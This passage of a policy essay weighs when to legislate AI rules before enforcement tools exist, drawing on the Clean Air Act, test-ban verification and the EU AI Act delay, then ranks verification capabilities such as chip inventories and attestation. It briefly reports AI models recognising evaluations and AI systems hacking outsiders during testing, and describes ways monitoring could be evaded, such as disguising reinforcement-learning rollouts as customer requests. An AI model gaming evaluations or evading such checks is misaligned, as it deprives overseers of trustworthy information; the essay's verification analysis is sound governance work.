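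The US Senate had already rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect very small explosions or ones muffled inside a large cavern. They also argued that the United States might need tests to keep its ageing weapons reliable, an objection unrelated to detection. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries, including the United States, have ratified it.

Advances in seismology later solved most of the verification problem that held up a full nuclear test ban in 1963, but a full ban still did not follow. The same could happen with a treaty on AI training. A government that says it is waiting for better verification may have other reasons not to sign, and those reasons will remain even if verification improves.

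### A limit that no carmaker could meet

For years, American rules on car exhaust waited for technology. In the 1950s, a Los Angeles County official wanted to require pollution controls on new cars. The county's lawyer advised that any such requirement would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market" (National Research Council, *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). This gave carmakers a reason not to develop such a device. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers for allegedly conspiring to delay the development of pollution controls.

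In 1970, Congress set a rule without waiting for the technology to meet it. It told carmakers to cut three pollutants by about 90% and left them to work out how. Senator Edmund Muskie, the law's main sponsor, said companies would have to do "what seems to be impossible at the present time". The limits below come from Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*.

| Pollutant | Original limit, grams per mile | First deadline (model year) | Deadline set in 1977 |
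|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 | 1975 | 1981 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 | 1976 | 1981, with the limit relaxed to 1.0 |

The law also had what one senator called a "realistic escape hatch". The new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could suspend the 1975 limits for one year if a carmaker had tried in good faith, the technology was not available, and a suspension was essential to the public interest. The EPA could not grant a suspension if the evidence, including an independent study by the National Academy of Sciences, indicated that the technology was available.

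### The court case over feasibility

Five vehicle makers applied for the suspension in 1972. The EPA refused, and four of them went to court. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Harold Leventhal reviewed the evidence for a federal appeals court. Of the 500 test cars on which companies had supplied data, only one had met the limits, and none had been driven the 50,000 miles for which the limits had to hold.

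The EPA had predicted that the companies could comply anyway, with the formula

emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor.

The last number could decide whether a car met the limit. For hydrocarbons from Ford's cars, the EPA used an average factor of 0.8, which meant that the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences had used 2.5. If a car emitted 0.3 grams per mile at 4,000 miles, the EPA's factor would give 0.24 grams per mile at 50,000 miles, below the limit of 0.41, while the Academy's would give 0.75, above it.

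The carmakers argued that "available" technology had to exist when they applied. The court disagreed because engineers could keep improving their designs during the two years before production. (The March text of the Chip Security Act, by contrast, ties feasibility to the date of enactment.) The EPA still had to show that its prediction was reliable, but it had not explained several assumptions or estimated its margin of error. The court sent the case back and gave the agency 60 days to decide again.

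Leventhal also compared the harm that each possible mistake would do. An EPA official had argued for refusing the suspension because the agency could relax the limits later if they proved impossible to meet, but could hardly tighten them after companies had relied on a suspension. Leventhal thought relaxing the limits late would be unfair to the company that had prepared best. Ford seemed to be ahead of General Motors. If Ford fitted expensive controls that made its cars drive worse, and the EPA then relaxed the limits for everyone, Ford would lose customers because it had taken the law seriously. An early one-year suspension would cause relatively little extra pollution, since the 1974 limits already required large cuts.

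This reasoning is persuasive and applies to AI companies too. A developer that spends heavily to meet a deadline will regret it if the government excuses its competitors a month before. But Leventhal also thought that limited exceptions, a "safety valve", could make it easier to insist on a strict rule, because officials would not have to choose between applying it unreasonably and giving it up.

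Chief Judge David Bazelon agreed with the result but admitted that he did not know enough to judge the EPA's statistics. He wanted the agency to let outside experts and the companies challenge its methods before it decided. That would also be good practice for AI, since few judges could assess a workload classifier's false-alarm rate on their own.

### What the deadline achieved

The EPA's *Decision of the Administrator* (April 1973) replaced the limits the law had set for 1975 with looser interim ones, which were still strict enough to change what carmakers built. No new car sold in the United States in 1974 had a catalytic converter, a device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. In 1975 more than 80% of them did. Lead in petrol damages converters, so the EPA also had to make sure that filling stations sold unleaded fuel.

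By 1975 manufacturers had won two delays, according to the Congressional Record, and hearings that year raised a new concern that converters produced sulphuric acid (White House, 1975). The full cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide came five and six years late, respectively. Still, in *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, Carlson (2026) reports that cars are now 99% cleaner than in 1970 and gives the converter much of the credit. The industry missed the law's original deadlines, but the law pushed it much faster than the earlier approach had.

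Forcing technology does not always work, even on the same companies. Around 1970, federal safety officials demanded that by 1973 and 1974 new cars protect occupants automatically in a crash, which in practice meant airbags. Progress was much slower. Lee and colleagues cite research by Gerard and Lave that attributes the difference to how credible the deadlines were. The safety agency could postpone its own deadlines, so carmakers had good reason to lobby it, whereas the EPA needed an act of Congress for longer delays. Lee and colleagues think this explanation neglects how complex the two technologies were and how closely carmakers had to work with suppliers.

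Three conditions helped the exhaust limits succeed. A few companies made most of the cars, so officials could follow each one's progress. The law regulated a measurable output, in grams per mile on a standard test. The penalties were severe. A company could not sell a model without a certificate and faced a fine of up to $10,000 for each car sold in violation.

The penalty was less credible than it appeared because, as Leventhal observed, the government would never shut down an industry on which about one in seven American jobs depended. The interim limits probably made the threat more believable, since a company could hardly expect relief from a limit its competitors were meeting. It also helped that converters already existed as prototypes. The National Research Council's definition of technology forcing includes such methods, which have worked in experiments but are not yet in wide commercial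 use.

Some AI rules meet these conditions fairly well. Only a few companies develop the most advanced models, and a regulator could measure how often a watermark survives cropping, or how often a chip answers a location check in time. But nobody has a measure like grams per mile for hidden objectives in a model, or for how much of a person's data remains in its weights. If lawmakers set a deadline for eliminating either, officials could not tell whether anyone had met it.

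Companies can also game a good measure. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly during it. Researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road. An AI model that recognises an evaluation poses a similar problem, though its developer may not have intended the deception.

### Europe's postponement

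The EU's case is different because the EU mostly lacked documents and public offices. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it does not specify what level is appropriate or how to measure it. Harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply these details. A company that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Without such a standard, the company has to defend its own interpretation of the requirements.

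These standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the duties, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The regulation postponed the duties for systems in listed uses, including recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

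According to FoxxeLabs' *EU AI Act High-Risk Rules Timeline Fractures*, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to tie the dates to the readiness of the standards and other guidance. The duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that this support was available, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The final law kept those two dates but dropped the link to readiness.

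A trigger would have protected companies from duties that started before the standards were ready. But companies could not have planned for an unknown date, and those whose employees sit on standards committees might have gained from slow work. Fixed dates avoid both problems, but the duties will now start even if the standards are late again. The regulation requires the Commission to have the support ready in time but sets no penalty if it fails, so companies bear the risk of a delay they may not have caused.

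The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty (European Parliament's *AI Act*, 2026). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only gained time, because the demands on high-risk systems remain excessive. ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* reports that large technology companies lobbied for more time, while some civil society groups saw the amendment as a retreat from hard-won rights.

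Delaying a rule can be sensible when people know what work remains. In 16 months, committees can write a standard and governments can staff an office, but nobody can promise a reliable test for hidden objectives. Delay also doesn't solve the problem of researchers having no agreed way to measure what a standard covers, which may leave the standard vague.

The delay also has a lasting drawback. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the new date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new units of the same model. A recruitment tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain exempt for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

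The EU did not wait for technology in every case. Providers of existing generative systems got only four extra months to start marking their output under Article 50. From 2 December 2026, the same regulation also bans AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. No filter blocks every such image, so a provider whose system was not designed for this purpose can comply by taking "reasonable and adequate" measures. Regulators judge these measures partly by the state of the art, so the duty becomes stricter as filters improve.

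### Laws that demand the impossible

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic argument against legislating too early. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he listed ways in which a ruler can fail to make law at all, including keeping the rules secret, making them contradict one another, and requiring people to do the impossible.

Fuller considered the reply that high demands can make people achieve more. A good teacher may ask for more than pupils can manage and then praise them for what they achieve. But an official cannot treat a lawbreaker this way, and must either punish someone who did everything possible, which is unjust, or ignore the violation, which weakens respect for the law.

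An AI rule that no developer can comply with could also make enforcement arbitrary. Suppose a law required every developer to prove that it had removed a person's data from its model, and all 40 developers in a country failed. An official with enough staff for only two cases would have to choose whom to prosecute, and might choose companies that had criticised the government. The other 38 would learn that they could ignore the law as long as they avoided angering the government.

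A rule that nobody can check may also give the public false assurance. A woman who receives official-looking confirmation that a company has erased her address from its model may stop worrying, even though a differently worded question would still reveal the address. Without the law, she would at least know that nobody had promised her anything. This seems the best reason to delay some AI rules, because the harm occurs even if officials never punish anyone.

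The Clean Air Act partly answers Fuller's objection. A law with a deadline requires compliance only once the deadline arrives, and the deadline itself can help make compliance possible by then. Companies invested in converters because they expected to need them. The suspension clause also let officials avoid the two bad choices Fuller described by excusing a company openly, for a limited time and for stated reasons. His objection remains strong against a deadline with no such clause, or one for a technology that nobody has shown to work even in a laboratory.

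### What a law can produce before it works

A rule adopted before the technology exists creates demand for it. Without a rule, no one would buy a catalytic converter, because the driver pays for it and everybody else breathes the cleaner air. The same is true of a tamper-resistant meter on an AI chip. Even negotiating a rule can create demand. From about 1960, the US government paid for a large programme of seismological research to support monitoring of a nuclear test ban, including standard seismographs in dozens of countries.

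An early law can also give regulators information. The settlement of the lawsuit over the carmakers' alleged conspiracy had barred them from sharing research on exhaust controls. Vinsel's *Establishing the State of the Art* calls the result an information vacuum. The EPA helped fill it through its suspension hearings, for which it summoned eight more manufacturers, along with makers of catalysts and other devices, and obtained their test results. The agency would have learned much less if Congress had waited for a finished device before passing a law.

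AI reporting duties can do the same with less risk of injustice, because companies can usually report facts about their own training runs, tests and incidents. A regulator can check even unverified reports against other evidence. Lawmakers should call these documents reports rather than certificates, so that nobody mistakes them for proof.

Institutions also take time to build. The EU had to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems partly because national authorities were not in place, a problem that better technology would not have fixed. Governments can start this work early, as they did for the 1996 nuclear test ban, when they built monitoring stations and trained analysts without waiting for the treaty to take effect.

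These arguments support passing many AI rules before the tools are complete, but not applying every penalty immediately. A legislature could require reports and fund an inspectorate right away, then set a later date for a technical duty such as tamper-resistant metering. Before that date, an independent body would test whether the leading companies could comply, and publish its methods and error rates. If the companies could not comply, the regulator could suspend the duty once, for a short period and with interim limits, before any company spent money on equipment it would not need.

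Lawmakers should delay imposing a duty when neither the company nor the regulator could tell whether anyone had complied. They can often regulate something closer to what they can observe instead, as the negotiators did in 1963. The compromise suggested for data erasure would do this by checking the next model's training data.

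## Which capabilities to build first

A legislature that passes a rule before the tools to enforce it exist still has to decide which tools to fund. The table lists the capability each of the eight rules needs and how ready that capability is for use against a company that might cheat and against a state. The ratings use Ansari's readiness scale, but those for evaluations, labelling, erasure and liability are rough estimates that do not come from Ansari.

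| Rule | Capability it needs | Against a company | Against a state | Best available substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Counting training computation and finding undeclared runs | Deployable for declared runs, near-term for hidden ones | Needs research | Auditors who compare chip records with the declared model and data |
| Licensing | Tests that show a model is safe enough | Needs research | Needs research | Resident assessors and gradual release |
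| Chip export controls | Proof of a chip's location | Near-term | Needs research | Registry and surprise inspections |
| Training treaty | Workload verification | Near-term | Needs research | Inspections, or shutting clusters down |
| Limits on automated AI research | A full account of company computing, sorted by purpose | Near-term | Needs research | Whistleblowers and minimum shares for other uses |
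| Content labelling | Durable marks and shared detectors | Deployable for marking, needs research against deliberate removal | Needs research | Test purchases from large providers |
| Data erasure | Proof that data no longer influences a model | Needs research | Needs research | Blocking answers and checking the next model's data |
| Liability | Records that link an agent to its operator | Deployable for logs, near-term for agent identifiers | Needs research | Legal presumptions and a compensation fund |

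### Tools that serve several rules

An inventory of advanced chips, with their owners and locations, would help enforce four of these rules. Officials need one to notice missing exports, find clusters that could train undeclared models, and check that a company's log covers all its computing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Summary* (2026) recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres don't train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. An inventory alone might be enough to enforce a treaty that limits how many chips each country owns, one of the alternatives Larsen wants researchers to work out in detail.

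Tamper-evident records would help enforce six of the rules, all except those on export controls and labelling. The same kind of log can show how a developer ran its safety tests, what data it trained on and what its agents did. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests that a treaty could require developers to give an independent body cryptographic commitments to every saved version of a model.

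Attestation could help enforce every rule except labelling, since a chip that signs reliable statements can report where it is, how much it has computed and which model it is running. Trustworthy evaluations would help with three rules. A licensing office needs them, and regulators could also use them to correct a compute threshold or adjust a cap on research.

Labelling gains little from any of these tools. It mainly needs shared detectors, which would not help with the other seven rules.

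### Scoring the options

Five criteria seem most relevant to deciding which capabilities to build first: how many rules a capability would help enforce, how quickly people could build and deploy it, whether a substitute exists, whether delay would make it impossible to build later, and how easily a government could misuse it for surveillance or control. The scores below run from 1 to 3, and a higher score is a stronger reason to build the capability first. Sensors outside the chip are included because they compete with attestation for funding.

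| Capability | Rules served | Speed | Lack of a substitute | Cost of delay | Safety from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| Tamper-evident records | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Trustworthy evaluations | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Attestation across a whole cluster | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| External sensors | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

In the first column, a capability earns three points for six or more rules and two points for three to five. The other scores are judgements. The inventory gets three points for the cost of delay because officials would have to trace every chip sold before the inventory began. Attestation gets only one point for safety from misuse because the same hardware can be used to lock chips. Ansari describes a RAND design in which a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires. A government could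 refuse to renew the licence of a company that had criticised it.

Records also score poorly on misuse because they can contain people's private conversations. The privacy-preserving methods that a Lawfare article describes for a treaty between the United States and China could reduce this danger.

The order depends on how much weight each criterion gets. A government preparing for a treaty in the mid-2030s might ignore speed and give double weight to the number of rules and the harm from delay. Attestation would then come first with 15 points, ahead of the inventory and evaluations with 14 each. Someone more worried about abuse might give double weight to safety from misuse and the lack of a substitute, which would put evaluations first with 17 points and the inventory second with 16. If dangerous models may arrive within a few years, it makes sense to give speed double weight. The inventory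 then leads with 15 points, and attestation falls to 11.

The inventory is first or within one point of first in all four versions, so it looks like the safest choice. But the differences are small, and changing a single score by one point could swap neighbours in the ranking. The criteria also leave out politics. Harack expects detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas, such as weapons, to face severe political difficulties, so tools for checking compliance might go unused even if they worked.

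A capability with a lower score may still have to start first if it takes longest to build.

### A start in 2027

On-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread, according to the earlier estimate. If chip companies start developing them in January 2027, they would become widespread between mid-2032 and January 2035.

Governments can require these capabilities because chip making is concentrated, but Ansari estimates that this concentration could end at any time between 2032 and 2036. To finish by January 2032, even the fastest project would have had to start by mid-2026. To finish by January 2036, a slow project has to start by January 2028 and a fast one by mid-2030. A government that waits until 2029 is therefore relying on development being fast and chip making staying concentrated.

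The new chips also take time to replace the old ones. Suppose the world's AI computing doubles every year, no chips are retired, and every new chip has the mechanism. After four years, about 6% of computing would still lack it. If computing grew by only 40% a year, the share would be 26%. Even the 6% would equal all the AI computing in the world when the first new chip shipped, which is more than enough for a secret project. Officials would need the inventory to track these older chips.

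AI will keep changing while monitoring mechanisms are being developed. According to Ansari, the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If this continued, the largest training runs in mid-2032 would use about 2,000 times as much computation as those of January 2027. Limits on money and electricity may slow this growth, but designers still have to guess what kind of cluster their mechanism will monitor.

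*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposed a treaty that relies on keeping track of chips. According to the paper, the plan was technically sufficient if countries adopted it at the time, but advances in AI would probably make it less effective. AI could also speed up the defensive work, for instance by making it easier to prove that a chip's design and software have no security flaws. But making and installing the chips would still take time.

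### Disclosures or inspectors

The AI Futures Project wants companies to start with verified compute disclosures. These need no new chips, and the auditor would be checking a company under domestic law rather than inspecting a foreign state. Lifland argues that hidden computing would also weaken rules on safeguards, since a company could switch the safeguards off on machines the auditor doesn't know about.

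In *AI 2040*, the Project's plan for an international slowdown, countries reach an agreement before they regulate seriously at home. In August 2026 the Project said it might be better to begin with domestic rules. It argued that these would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and fewer advanced methods to steal.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that a deal with China does not have to wait for new technology. Inspectors from both countries would get broad physical access to the leading AI companies and could read their internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. AI Frontiers expects this access to be enough to verify even detailed rules, such as a ban on autonomous AI research.

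The plan needs less technology but much more access, which companies have been reluctant to give even to an evaluator they chose to work with. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how METR gathered information from AI companies for its Frontier Risk Report. METR could ask about specific concerns but could not ask open-ended questions, such as how a company trained its models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see everything the companies had shared.

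Companies like these would be unlikely to let Chinese inspectors read their messages unless a law forced them to, so disclosures seem the better first step at home. Governments could use the inspectors only in an emergency in which they would accept losing some secrets.

### Inference before training

*AI 2040* proposes starting with ways to verify that a data centre runs only permitted models (inference) and developing ways to verify training later. Inference is easier to check because inspectors can repeat a single answer without repeating months of work. Verifying inference also has commercial uses. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, proof of which model is running would help customers and auditors confirm that it is the version outsiders tested, and help developers detect tampering by their own staff.

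There is also a political argument for better tools. In *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a summary by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that a training pause today would probably mean shutting down data centres. Better tools would let them run again, making a treaty less costly and therefore more likely.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes several measures that could make a data centre nearly useless for training. Inspectors could have its memory wiped every few minutes, before a company could save and copy an updated model. They could also recompute enough of its output to leave less than 0.01% of the capacity for hidden data. Either measure would probably stop training with current algorithms, and finding a way round it would take at least a year unless AI sped up the research. But the measures might take about a year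 to put in place, and no known prototype reaches these levels.

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, accepts that work on inference-only verification is useful but objects to putting most of the field's technical and political effort into it. Verifying training is arguably harder, but it would allow a treaty to permit some training. Without that ability, a treaty may have to forbid all training in monitored data centres, including small runs for medicine or safety research, and a government that could accept limits on training might refuse to ban it entirely.

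The line between inference and training is also less clear than the plan suggests. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer then uses them to adjust its weights. If the attempts take 80% of the computing, a country could produce them in monitored data centres, disguised as ordinary customer requests, and hide only the other 20%. If inspectors controlled which weights the data centres used, the attempts would come from an older version of the model and be less useful, but probably not worthless.

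There is also a low-tech way to start. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests putting the chips in a data centre in Greenland and having an American and a Chinese technician jointly set up each one to run a fixed model. If this took ten minutes per chip, 50 pairs working eight hours a day could set up 100,000 chips in about six weeks. Both countries would still need guards and seals afterwards.

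Starting with tools that verify inference makes sense because they are closer to use and have paying customers. Governments should therefore spend more of their own money on tools that verify training, which few companies have a commercial reason to develop.

### New chips or sensors on old ones

Built-in hardware could provide precise readings for every chip without a site visit. Ansari suggests using the counters in existing chips for domestic rules with cooperative companies, and sealed guarantee processors for international agreements. Sensors outside the chip provide less precise readings but work with the chips already in use.

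Which capability to build first depends on who controls the machine being checked. *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* (Trager, 2025) distinguishes developers checking a system they control from outsiders checking one that somebody else operates. Chip security mostly grew out of the first problem. According to MIRI, today's protections aren't designed to stop a well-resourced attacker from extracting a chip's private key and signing false reports. By contrast, to falsify the readings of a sensor that measures electric current, a state would have to change the actual electricity use.

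Both approaches need better tamper detection, because someone could open a sensor's case as well as a chip's. Work on enclosures that reveal tampering would therefore be useful whichever approach succeeds. At the May workshop, Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the hardware. Sensors and inspectors are the only realistic choice for a treaty in the next few years, but work on new chips should start now if governments want them in the 2030s.

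### Testing models or counting computation

Some researchers would put evaluations first. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues that AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to check them, and wants public, standardised tests that include formal reasoning checks. Taylor, who founded the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, contrasts AI systems that hacked outsiders during testing with an OpenAI system whose mathematical results came with independently checkable proofs. Requiring such proofs is an attractive approach for software, where people can often state exactly what a program should do, but nobody has yet defined as exactly what it means for a model not to deceive its users.

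*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) opposes making a slowdown depend on whether auditors accept a company's argument that its model is safe. It compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake only at the edge. Nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Under commercial pressure, auditors might then approve dangerous models, giving companies an official endorsement. The approach would also miss dangers that don't come from releasing a model, such as the theft of new research methods.

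A limit on computing avoids these judgements because it applies before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. But it cannot show when the danger has passed or whether the limit was strict enough. Lifland, who favours compute disclosures, still considers capability measurements necessary for some slowdown plans and highly desirable for all of them. A government that has to choose could use computing limits to gain time, and should spend part of that time improving the tests so that it has a better basis for lifting the limits than it had for imposing them.

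### Who does the work and who pays

Governments have put large sums into evaluation and AI safety research. In 2023 the British government gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that later became the AI Security Institute. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder, set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical safety guarantees.

Compute verification is a small field. *AI Verification is needed*, by Amodo, a company that develops verification systems, dates the field to a 2020 paper published a month before GPT-3. A workshop in May 2026 drew just over 100 researchers and engineers, and another, initiated by the Future of Life Institute, drew about 40 people, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*. Amodo, Lucid Computing and RAND were hiring in 2026 to build prototypes.

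Philanthropy pays for some of this work, but few amounts are public. Coefficient Giving, a large funder, runs an incubator for people who want to start organisations in the field. The May workshop's organisers offered quick research grants. The Institute for Progress offers $10,000 for each winning proposal on verification or evaluation, plus help finding a team and further funding.

At $2 per chip-hour, $10,000 would rent 100 chips for about two days. A serious test, in which one team tries to hide forbidden work from another on 300 chips for 90 days, would cost about $1.3 million in chip time alone. That is about 1.5% of the cost of the $86 million training run in the earlier example, so a single government could easily afford several such tests.

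AI companies fund the work that is useful to them. Members of Anthropic's fellowship programmes helped to develop its inference proofs, which the company can use to reassure customers. No company has a similar reason to pay for a national chip inventory, or for a team that spends three months trying to fool a treaty sensor, so public funders should pay for these first.
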